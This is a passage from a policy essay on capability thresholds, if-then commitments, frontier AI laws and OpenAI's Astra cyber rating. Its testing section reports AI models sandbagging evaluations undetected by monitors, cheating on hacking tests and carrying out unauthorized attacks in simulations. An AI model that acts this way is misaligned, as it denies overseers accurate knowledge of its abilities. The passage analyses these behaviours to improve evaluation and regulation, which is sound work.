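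| Money or authority | Tax on company shares | Token tax and public stakes in AI companies | Missing: only candidate taxes for the top tier | Tax on AI companies | Federal government pays for extensions; data center tax is separate |
| Certifying body | Official statistics; independent commission runs the fund | Missing: a statute would have to name one | Partly there: a new unit would flag early signals | Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes U-4; Treasury runs the tax | Labor Department, as in the present program |
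| Switching off | Index falls to 33 | Missing: a statute would have to set a rule | Vague: temporary support ends as the job market recovers | Rates fall with U-4; Treasury can suspend the tax | Extension ends as unemployment falls |

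## Drawing a capability line for regulation

An income trigger depends on statistics about a whole economy, but a safety rule can depend on what a single AI model can do. Such a rule requires the developer to take expensive precautions only once its model crosses a *capability threshold*, and requires little or nothing before then.

An example with invented numbers shows what a capability line saves. Suppose safeguards for a model cost $1 billion a year, including the benefits people lose while they wait for it, and prevent 80 percent of the attacks the model would make possible. Suppose also that one attack would do $1 trillion of damage, which is plausible for a pandemic. If the model raises the yearly chance of an attack by half a percentage point, the safeguards prevent 0.8 × 0.005 × $1 trillion, or $4 billion, of expected damage a year. If a weaker model raises the chance by only a thousandth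 of a percentage point, the same safeguards prevent $8 million, far less than they cost. The line belongs where cost and benefit are equal, at an added chance of 0.125 percentage points. Nobody can measure chances that finely, so proposals describe a dangerous ability instead.

In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Holden Karnofsky explains *if-then commitments*. If an AI model has capability X, its developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay the model if they aren't ready. As with an income trigger, people with different forecasts can accept such a commitment, because those who doubt that AI will reach capability X expect developers to pay for little more than tests.

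An article in Transformer, a publication about AI policy, argues that if-then rules can satisfy calls for "evidence-based policy." Many opponents of AI regulation want evidence of danger before any rules apply. An if-then rule lets tests provide that evidence, so nobody has to wait for a disaster. Agreement on such a rule may not last, though, because someone who doubts the danger today can also doubt the test results.

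### From a dangerous capability to a delay

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could help a novice build a chemical or biological weapon.

The capability is advice good enough to give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person is college-educated and has perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. Karnofsky suggests that "substantial" could mean more than 10 percent.

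In the ideal test, researchers would give some novices the AI model and others only search engines and textbooks, then count how many in each group managed to make a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, because it would mean making real weapons. Researchers can instead set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with harmless materials, but this is slow and expensive. In 2024 most tests were much easier, such as sets of questions about biology. A model that does badly on easy questions probably can't guide a novice, but a good score doesn't prove that it can. Because test results can mislead in either direction, a developer can leave a margin for error by introducing the safeguards once tests show that a model is getting close to the capability line.

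Safeguards must reliably stop even determined users from getting the advice out of the model, and must make it very unlikely that terrorists could steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Theft matters because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. To test the protections against users, a developer can hire specialists to try to get around them, and accept the protections only if the specialists fail.

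If the developer can't provide both safeguards, it must not release or even store the model until it can. In practice, it would have to pause training when tests show the line is near, or it would create a model it isn't allowed to keep.

A developer that publishes its weights could never meet these conditions. Karnofsky leaves open whether the rule should apply to open models, because they have large benefits and some risks might justify better security without justifying a ban on publication. A legislature would have to decide, because if the rule exempted open models, anyone who wanted the dangerous advice would download one.

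### Which capabilities deserve a tripwire

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes six *tripwires*, meaning capabilities that would set off the commitment:

- advising a nonexpert on a chemical or biological weapon
- helping a moderately funded state program develop far more damaging weapons of that kind
- raising a moderately funded state's hacking ability to that of the top intelligence services
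- greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable software flaws
- making professional persuasion, such as political campaigning, far more effective per dollar
- automating AI research, or dramatically accelerating it

A capability can serve as a trigger for regulation if it could plausibly lead to a catastrophe, testers could design a test for it, it might arrive fairly soon, and the safeguards against it would be difficult to implement. The last condition is useful to a legislature because easy precautions don't need a trigger and can start now.

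The potential damage must also be very large. Karnofsky looked for threats with a real chance of doing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. Fraud is a poor candidate because banks would probably react to the first incidents and stop the losses from growing, which nobody could do in a pandemic.

The case for regulation is stronger for some of the six tripwires than for others. Karnofsky considers it probably weaker for the two hacking capabilities, partly because defenders can use the same AI to repair their software. NotPetya, one of the most expensive attacks on record, did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 2017, while a pandemic can cost trillions. For persuasion, the best response might be to let everyone use the model, so that people who break the rules don't gain an advantage. A statute that required the same safeguards for all six would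 therefore be a mistake.

Karnofsky also suggests pairing each tripwire with a *limit eval*, the hardest test that is practical to run. In the novice example, a model would have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passes may still lack the dangerous ability in the real world, but no practical test remains that could show this, so the developer should assume the model has it. A statute could use the same rule to settle disputes about whether a model has a dangerous capability.

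### Capability, compute, revenue or harm

A capability is hard to measure, so legislators have looked for a proxy. The usual choice is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. A common approximation is

Training compute = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens in the training text

Training a model with 500 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations. Developers can calculate this before training starts, so they know which rules will apply.

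| What the law uses | When the answer is available | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested capability | During or after training | A model that has memorized the test answers | A model whose testers didn't get its best performance |
| Training compute | Before training | A huge model with no dangerous skills | A small model that is efficient or specialized |
| Developer revenue | After each financial year | A large company with a harmless model | A startup with a dangerous one |
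| Harm already seen | After the harm | Harm that investigators wrongly blame on AI | The first disaster |

Revenue is the weakest guide to danger, though a revenue threshold works well for its purpose, which is to spare small companies the paperwork. Compute is a better guide, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it, so a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. Waiting for harm works for problems that build up through many small incidents. Karnofsky thinks if-then commitments suit those problems badly, because regulators can notice the incidents and react.

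Tested capability is the closest trigger to what people fear, but a law can't use it alone. Someone has to test a model to find out whether it has crossed the line, and requiring tests of every model would burden the developers of harmless ones. A sensible law would use compute to decide who must test, and the test results to decide who must have safeguards. Proven harm can then lead to an investigation, in case both steps failed.

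### What four laws use

Most current law has the first step and little of the second.

| Law | Training compute | Annual revenue | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | No threshold | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million for the main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
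| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million for the main duties | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million for the main duties | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 72 hours; annual independent audit | January 2027; framework and audit in 2028 |

The European law comes closest to naming a capability. Its stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk," which mainly means models with "high-impact capabilities" that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training compute passes 10^25 operations, but a company can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below that threshold. So although the formal criterion is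 capability, the law mostly relies on compute to identify which models meet it.

The American laws use compute and revenue directly. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the California act, shows that the compute figure covers later fine-tuning as well as the original training. If a company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 5 × 10^25 to fine-tune it, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes it a "frontier model." The revenue figure covers the previous calendar year and includes affiliated companies, so a corporation can't avoid the law by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

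New York copied these definitions, as New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows, and so did Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, since companies offer the same models in every state. Four invented developers show how the thresholds work:

| Developer | Training compute | Annual revenue | State duties | Extra EU duties |
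|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a large AI company | 2 × 10^26 | $30 billion | All | Yes |
| B, a startup | 2 × 10^26 | $200 million | Basic reports on new models; incident reports | Yes |
| C, a large company with a smaller model | 6 × 10^25 | $30 billion | None | Yes |
| D, a laboratory with a specialized biology model | 10^24 | $5 million | None | No |

Filling in the table requires no knowledge of what these models can do. Developer D's model might be the most useful of the four to someone designing a pathogen, yet none of the laws' special duties would apply to it.

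### Duties that wait for a capability

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and how it applies safeguards based on the results. This gives if-then commitments legal force, but the company chooses both the thresholds and the safeguards. One company could require strong safeguards when a model gives a novice modest help, another could wait until the model matches a team of experts, and both would comply. A company can also change its framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

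The penalties are small. In New York, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. A company with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 18 minutes. The fine alone would not make such a company keep a promise that delayed a major model by three months. Bad publicity might, and so might the independent auditors that large developers in Illinois must hire every year from 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and from tying payment to the audit's results.

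The states also require companies to report "critical safety incidents." Most of these involve harm, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. The exception is when a model, outside a test designed to provoke this, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This is the closest the state laws come to a trigger based on a model's behavior, and it only requires a report. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would go somewhat further by counting loss of control as an incident even if nobody gets hurt (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*).

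New York nearly adopted a stronger rule. The legislature's 2025 version of the RAISE Act, which Alex Bores sponsored, barred developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm," according to Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). That prohibition would have blocked only dangerous models, whatever the company's own framework allowed. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, replaced the original text with language much closer to California's.

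None of the four laws names a specific capability, a test for it and the safeguards that must follow. The EU does require companies to do more to reduce serious risks as their models become more dangerous, and companies that sign its voluntary code of practice agree to define risk levels in advance. But there too, the companies initially propose those levels themselves.

### The bill Anthropic circulated

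In June 2026 Anthropic proposed letting the government block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" (The Next Web, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). This would be a much stronger response than requiring a published framework. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending (Quartz, 2026).

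In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A judge in Washington, D.C., would make the decision, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

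The threshold is high because of the word "imminent," not the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. California, New York and Illinois use the same figures to define catastrophic risk, and Karnofsky's test for a tripwire requires at least ten times as much damage. Suppose tests show that a model could guide a novice through making a weapon, and the work would take six months. On the day of release, the government can't name an attacker or a target, so a judge could reasonably find that nothing is imminent. By the time somebody has started work, the model has been available for months. If the company has published the weights, a court order comes too late.

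The draft also relies on outside evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department. The companies they assess could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Evaluators would have to alert the department within 72 hours of completing an assessment that found an imminent risk, so a grave danger that would take a year to develop might not trigger an alert. The June framework listed AI that speeds up AI development as a fourth danger, but it isn't among the three for which the draft would let the government block a model.

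Safety advocates reacted angrily. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is now, if courts treated the bill's procedure as the only one available. Hashim also fears that passing a weak bill would use up the current political interest in AI and prevent a stronger law later.

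Anthropic replied that the draft contains "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" and represents the proposals it has argued for since June. That second claim is hard to reconcile with the change from "significant" to "imminent." The draft would also override some state AI laws. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic conceded that the wording of the override was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A narrower override would protect the state laws, but it wouldn't lower the threshold for blocking a model.

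There is a good argument for involving a court, because blocking a model could cost its developer billions of dollars and an administration might abuse the power to punish a company it dislikes. But a law could protect companies without demanding proof of imminent disaster. For example, if an evaluator found that a model had crossed a named capability line, the law could delay its release for 30 days. To extend the delay, the government would have to persuade a judge that the safeguards were inadequate. A mistaken finding would still cost the company money, but much less than an indefinite ban would.

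### Is it too early to fix the line in law?

In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky, who supports if-then commitments, thought it was probably too early to require companies by law to follow specific ones, because nobody knew enough about which capabilities to worry about, how to test for them or which safeguards would work. In his view, companies would experiment first, auditors and industry standards would follow, and legislators would then adopt what had proved practical, perhaps in as little as two years.

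In the same period, Transformer described three options: companies could make voluntary promises, governments could force companies to write and keep their own commitments, or governments could write the commitments themselves. The article favored the second option, on the grounds that companies under competitive pressure will ignore promises nobody enforces. Waiting for a model to cross a line before legislating could also mean another two years without rules. California, New York and Illinois have since chosen the second option.

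The case for letting companies draw every line is weaker than it was two years ago. Models are now far more capable, so there is less time to learn by trial and error. A mistaken line is still harder to correct in a statute than in a company's policy, but a legislature could specify the capability in the law and let an agency revise the tests for it.

Some safety advocates think the whole conditional strategy was a mistake. Much of the field's talent and money went into building tests and persuading companies to adopt commitments, and these advocates think it should have gone into rules that take effect immediately, such as liability for harm, limits on new data centers or compulsory audits. They argue that a promise to act later let politicians and companies avoid acting at all, and that nobody has worked out how to connect a capability test to a law. The four laws largely support the last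 complaint.

Defenders answer that immediate restrictions had even less political support, so giving up on conditional rules would not have led to immediate ones. They also credit the approach with establishing a routine in which companies test for dangerous capabilities and add safeguards to match. By late 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published detailed frameworks for doing this, and sixteen companies had agreed to write one. Some defenders add that an early pause would have meant losing valuable safety research while preventing little harm, because the models of 2023 were not very dangerous.

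The history of the state laws supports the defenders' view of what was politically possible. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made companies write and follow safety plans and let the state sue them over serious harm. SB 53 kept the requirement for safety plans but dropped the liability. New York also kept that requirement but dropped the ban on models with unreasonable risks. The critics can reply that these requirements survived because they burdened companies so little. They may also be right that a stronger campaign for direct rules would have changed what was possible, though nobody can test that now.

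Both sides could support a modest next step. In 2024, all three companies' frameworks included a threshold for help with chemical or biological weapons, so a legislature could set a minimum standard for that capability, with a required test and safeguards. Companies could set stricter standards, and would still write their own rules for dangers that experts understand less well.

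## Telling when a capability line has been crossed

Deciding whether an AI model near a capability threshold has crossed it can take weeks. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a dangerous level of hacking ability in a new model, Astra. It needed another 25 days to conclude that Astra had reached that level.

### From a written threat to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out a procedure that starts with a written description of a threat. It has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of danger. For biological weapons, a model reaches High if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. Fixing the year is sensible because if testers compared each model with the latest tools, including other AI models, no single model might ever seem to add much.

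OpenAI then runs automated tests that stand in for the threat. For each test, it decides beforehand what score would suggest that a model has reached the threshold. Experts can follow up with slower work, such as laboratory studies. The final decision rests on "holistic judgment" rather than the score alone, and that judgment includes how far the company trusts the test.

Testers try to get the model's best performance by using a version that rarely refuses and the best supporting software available. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since other people may later find ways to get better performance from the same model.

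The number of attempts also matters. Suppose a model succeeds at an attack in 5 percent of tries. Ten test runs would all fail about 60 percent of the time, and the testers might conclude that the model can't carry out the attack. An attacker who tried 100 times would almost certainly succeed at least once. Testers need 59 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success.

Developers also need a safety margin, because models improve while the safeguards are being built. A simple rule is

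Warning line = danger line / 2^(time needed to prepare / time in which capability doubles)

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures hacking ability by the length of the tasks that models can complete reliably, where length is the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Suppose the danger line is a 40-hour task and the safeguards take six months to build. Work on the safeguards should then begin when models can handle 24-hour tasks if the first estimate is right, or 16.5-hour tasks if the second is. A developer that relied on the first estimate when the second was right would finish the safeguards about two and a half months after models reached the danger line.

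OpenAI's staff report their results to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, which recommends what to do. Top management decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outside testers can supply evidence but have no vote.

### What happened at two real lines

Anthropic's policy creates a safety margin by putting the burden of proof on the company. Stricter safeguards apply when a model reaches a threshold, and also when Anthropic hasn't yet established that the model is "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic explained this when it first used the rule, for Claude Opus 4. That was on May 22, 2025, according to Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

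Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the stand-in tasks, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard," its name for the stricter safeguards, though it had not determined that Opus 4 was over the line. The safeguards included filters to block help with biological weapons and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. They were ready at launch because Anthropic had started preparing them when its previous model, though well below the line, showed enough progress to suggest that later models would soon be near or over it. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the line.

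OpenAI used almost the same wording about Astra a year later. A model reaches the Critical threshold for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI decided | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" | Paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules |
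| August 18 | Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold | Kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| August 28 | New safety and security requirements were in place | Restarted a large training run |
| September 1 | "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold" | Planned to limit access to its most advanced hacking abilities |
| September 3 | The safeguards were sufficient for release | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

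The first announcement was OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of the burden on the company. Monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covered, and much of the work on Astra stopped until staff could move it to more secure systems. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links that pause to a separate incident, in which AI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The pause is therefore weak evidence of what a capability threshold can achieve.

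If a model reached Critical, the 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development", not just slow down, until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. The company had expected to update the framework before any model got that far, but it was still rewriting the document in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI therefore had to decide what Critical safeguards were while developing a model that might need them. Work that met the new rules continued, and OpenAI can argue that this fits the framework because it had specified the safeguards by then. However, OpenAI wrote the standard, met it and approved the result itself in less than four weeks.

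Independent evidence came on December 1 from the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI also rates Critical, broke in on every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and that the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute said the result supported the Critical rating. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency said organizations must reassess their resilience now.

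The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, which is the right way to measure a capability because a thief who stole the weights could remove them too. The result is less convincing because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models a head start. Timing is a bigger problem for designing a trigger. GPT-6 Astra had already been on the market for three months, so a legal trigger based on this result would have come too late to delay the release.

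### Where testing goes wrong

AISI expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved "for a lot longer," according to Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. No model had beaten the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April. A test is *saturated* when models get nearly full marks on it. It can still show that a model has passed one line, but not how close the model is to the next. The usual remedy is to build harder tests before they are needed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, an outside company that tests models for OpenAI, used 226 challenges grouped by predicted difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, so this test should still be able to measure a stronger model.

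A model can also get a perfect score from memory. GPT-6 Astra got 100 percent on a public test of known software flaws, some of which may have been in its training data. OpenAI replaced the test with one of 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and Astra still did far better than its predecessor.

Other tests measure the wrong skill. The AI Security Institute (AISI) used to adapt puzzles from public hacking competitions, but these were too simple and unrealistic, and rarely included the monitoring a real attacker would face. The institute built more realistic simulated networks for this reason, as Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. Even so, a company's security staff might still catch a model that succeeds on one of these networks. Models also cheat by getting the score without doing the task as intended. In July 2026, the institute reported cheating in all its tests of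 hacking ability. Reading the record of what a model did can reveal the cheating, and the institute has published software to help testers do this.

More worryingly, a model might deliberately do worse on tests, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on tests without its monitors noticing. The experiments pushed the model to evade the monitors, so they don't show that Astra has ever hidden an ability on its own initiative, but they do show that monitors might miss it if a model did. Possible signs of sandbagging include a model writing in its reasoning that it is probably being tested, or doing better in ordinary use than in tests. OpenAI's framework proposes either finding a way to get the model's full performance or assuming the highest level of ability it could plausibly have. The second option is safer but would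 cause more false alarms.

Some abilities appear only after the official test. AISI has found that models solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power, so a test that uses little can miss abilities that a well-funded attacker would find. Further training can also improve a model's performance. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an updated version of one Anthropic model succeeded on an AISI network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. With so few attempts, that difference could be luck, but the updated model also beat a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten. To catch later gains, a law could require new tests at fixed intervals and after every major update, with more computing power each time.

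The last fault is that companies judge their own models. The public learns when a company declares that a model has crossed a line, but may never hear about a close case in which the company decided otherwise. Outsiders and companies can also disagree about what a company promised. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became OpenAI's first model to reach its High threshold for hacking. A watchdog called the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI then failed to keep its safety commitments (Fortune, 2026).

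Different testers can also reach very different conclusions about the same model's safety. OpenAI set up situations that tempted a model to attack nearby systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56 percent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. On September 28, 2026, four weeks after OpenAI published those figures, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unauthorized attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The tests differed, so both results can be correct, but a regulator who saw only the first would have been far too reassured. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) itself warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

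Outside testing before release would help with this, though testers still depend on the developer for access to a model without its safeguards. A law could guarantee that access and give someone other than the developer the power to declare that a line has been crossed.

### Lines that people would once have drawn

Some safety advocates argue that AI has already crossed the lines that matter. An if-then commitment written in 2020, they say, might have called for a pause if an AI model deceived people or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done such things, or come close. These advocates want companies to act as though they had made that commitment, and to stop development until safety researchers at least agree on what safeguards are needed. They don't think doubts about whether a model really crossed a line justify continuing, because a pause is meant for cases where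 a model looks potentially dangerous.

This is a reasonable complaint about how people adjust to each new ability. If people decide that every line was too cautious once a model reaches it, no commitment will ever require anyone to act.

The main reply is that people in 2020 had poor intuitions about which abilities were dangerous. OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because of concerns about misuse. According to Fortune (2025), GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs but often drifted into gibberish in longer passages. A law based on those fears would have restricted a nearly harmless model. Deception in a laboratory test may be a warning sign, but it is different from the ability to cause a disaster, and a developer can't determine from it alone which safeguard to add.

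That reply is convincing about some of the old lines, but it doesn't show that all of them were too low. People with poor intuitions can underestimate a danger as well as exaggerate it. The absence of a catastrophe so far might mean that the models were harmless, that the safeguards worked or that people were lucky.

Nobody wrote retroactive commitments down, which is another problem with them. People choosing the lines today already know what models have done, so they can easily pick lines that models have crossed. The Critical threshold is a better test of whether companies keep their word, because OpenAI published it well before Astra existed. A company that wants to relax a written line should have to name the evidence that changed its mind and explain why that evidence would have justified a higher line from the start.

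### What each kind of mistake costs

How sure should anyone be before acting? Let *p* be the probability that the feared event has really happened, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the extra cost of a miss. Acting is better when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

In the earlier example of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, safeguards cost $1 billion a year and prevented $4 billion of expected damage. A false alarm wastes the $1 billion. A miss costs $4 billion in damage but saves the $1 billion, so *M* is $3 billion. The developer should add the safeguards if there is more than a 25 percent chance that the model has the ability. If an attack would do ten times as much damage, a 2.5 percent chance is enough. For the worst dangers, it is therefore sensible to require safeguards when the developer "cannot rule out" the ability, and demanding proof of the ability first would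 be far too strict.

A false alarm about a capability is also easier to undo than a missed one. A company can remove safeguards from a model that turns out to be harmless, but nobody can recall a pathogen or a set of published weights. The line should therefore be lower for a developer that plans to publish its model, since it can't add safeguards afterward. Restricting a closed model, even when the restriction is justified, may only delay the spread of a dangerous capability. In 2026, the AI Security Institute found that two leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A delay of a few months can still help if software companies use it to fix flaws.

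False alarms about hacking do more harm than false alarms about biological weapons because many more people need hacking skills for defense. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to get in the way of some legitimate security work at first. If a restriction stops a hospital's security team from finding a flaw, an attacker may find it later. This is a reason to set the hacking line somewhat higher, or to give verified defenders access while restricting everyone else.

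The costs are different for a basic income tied to the capital share. Suppose, with invented figures, that paying someone $3,800 unnecessarily costs the economy $400, because the taxes that fund it discourage some work and investment. If a payment comes six months late but the government backdates it in full, the delay costs the recipient $200 in interest and fees. Under the formula, the government should pay only if there is at least a 67 percent chance that the capital share has crossed the threshold. It can therefore wait for revised statistics, as long as the law entitles people to the money from the quarter of the crossing and not from the day officials confirm it.

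Backdating doesn't help someone who has already been evicted. If the delay costs a household $2,000, the required probability falls to 17 percent. People who have just lost their jobs are the most likely to be harmed by a delay, and unemployment insurance can reach them without any finding about the capital share. Those benefits should start on early evidence. The universal payment can wait for better data because it goes mostly to people who still have other income.

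## Protecting a trigger from repeal, tampering and drift

A well-designed trigger can still fail if a later government repeals it, interferes with its indicator or lets its threshold go out of date. In the earlier cost example, acting now was cheaper than using a trigger if the risk of repeal was above about 53 percent. Even an honest and far-sighted government may repeal a trigger, because the policy that was best to promise may no longer be the best one to carry out when the promise falls due.

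### Why governments break good promises

Economists call this problem *time inconsistency*. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrate it with a flood plain. A government wants nobody to build houses there, so it announces that it won't pay for dams and levees. But once the houses exist, protecting them is worth the cost. People foresee this and build, and the government pays for the levees. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a credible rule solves this, because if it keeps people from building on the flood plain, nobody needs flood relief later.

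A law that halts dangerous AI models has the same weakness. In the earlier example, safeguards cost $1 billion a year and prevented $4 billion of expected damage. Suppose a developer finishes a model without safeguards and needs three months to add them, and a halt of that length would cost it $5 billion. The halt would prevent only about $1 billion of expected damage, so a government that considers only the decision in front of it will allow the release. A developer that expects this has little reason to prepare. If it is sure the government will enforce the halt, it will have the safeguards ready and no halt will be needed. Preparing is worth the $1 billion once the developer puts the chance of a halt above roughly 20 percent.

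Workers who trust that a basic income will last may accept automation they would otherwise have resisted through strikes or votes. Once the machines are in place, cutting the income saves money and can't undo that acceptance. Workers who expect the cut will refuse to accept automation in exchange for the income.

Investors need some protection too. Kydland and Prescott discuss proposals to tax away oil companies' "excessive" profits. Such a tax can't change past investments, but companies that expect more taxes like it will invest less in new supply. The *k* in the capital-share formula, which sets how much of the extra capital income goes to the public, is therefore a promise to investors as well as to the public. If a legislature raised it from 0.4 to 1 whenever profits were high, companies would invest less and there would be less income to share.

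Kydland and Prescott want rules to be simple enough that everyone can see when a government breaks them, and slow to change except in emergencies. They suggest that new rules for taxes, spending and the money supply take effect only after two years. That delay would suit a payment formula but not a capability threshold. The AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which would mean about 34-fold growth in two years. Congress also can't stop a later Congress from repealing both the rule and the delay, so how long a trigger lasts depends mostly on who would fight its repeal.

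### Which automatic rules have lasted

In 1997 Congress tried to hold Medicare's spending on doctors to a target linked to economic growth. Under the *sustainable growth rate* formula, doctors' fees fell if spending went over the target. Fees fell by about 5 percent in 2002, and doctors protested. From 2003 on, Congress overrode every cut, passing 17 temporary laws before it repealed the formula in 2015. The formula kept a running total of overspending, which most of the overrides did not erase, so the scheduled cut grew from about 4 percent for 2003 to about 27 percent for 2012, and each override made the next cut harder to allow.

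The Budget Control Act of 2011 set up automatic cuts to defense and domestic programs, known as *sequestration*, that would take effect if a congressional committee couldn't agree on $1.2 trillion of savings over ten years. Each party was supposed to dislike the cuts enough to make a deal. The committee failed anyway, and the cuts began in March 2013. Budget deals in 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2019 then raised the spending limits, the first by about $63 billion over two years and the last by about $320 billion. However, a 2 percent cut in Medicare payments survived. Congress suspended it during the pandemic but has repeatedly extended it, because the projected savings help offset the cost of other bills.

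Automatic Social Security increases have lasted since 1975, though Congress delayed one by six months in 1983, when the pension fund was nearly out of money. Pensioners have little legal protection, since the Supreme Court ruled in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960) that workers have no property right to future benefits. Their main protection is political, because tens of millions of people would notice a missing increase.

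The rules that failed took money from organized groups in large steps, while the pension formula pays people a little more almost every year. The Medicare cut probably lasted because it was small and ending it would have forced Congress to find the money elsewhere.

A basic income will probably be hard to repeal once people receive it, but before the first payment it has no recipients to defend it, while the owners who would have to pay for it can already lobby against it. The $50 monthly payment floor described earlier would give everyone something to defend from the start. Universal basic capital has further protection because the government must compensate people for any shares it takes from them, though it could still tax the dividends.

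A capability rule is more vulnerable to repeal because it imposes a large cost on a few companies, and the people it saves from an attack will never know it saved them. Duties that increase in stages would be easier to keep in place than a rule that does nothing for years and then blocks a product.

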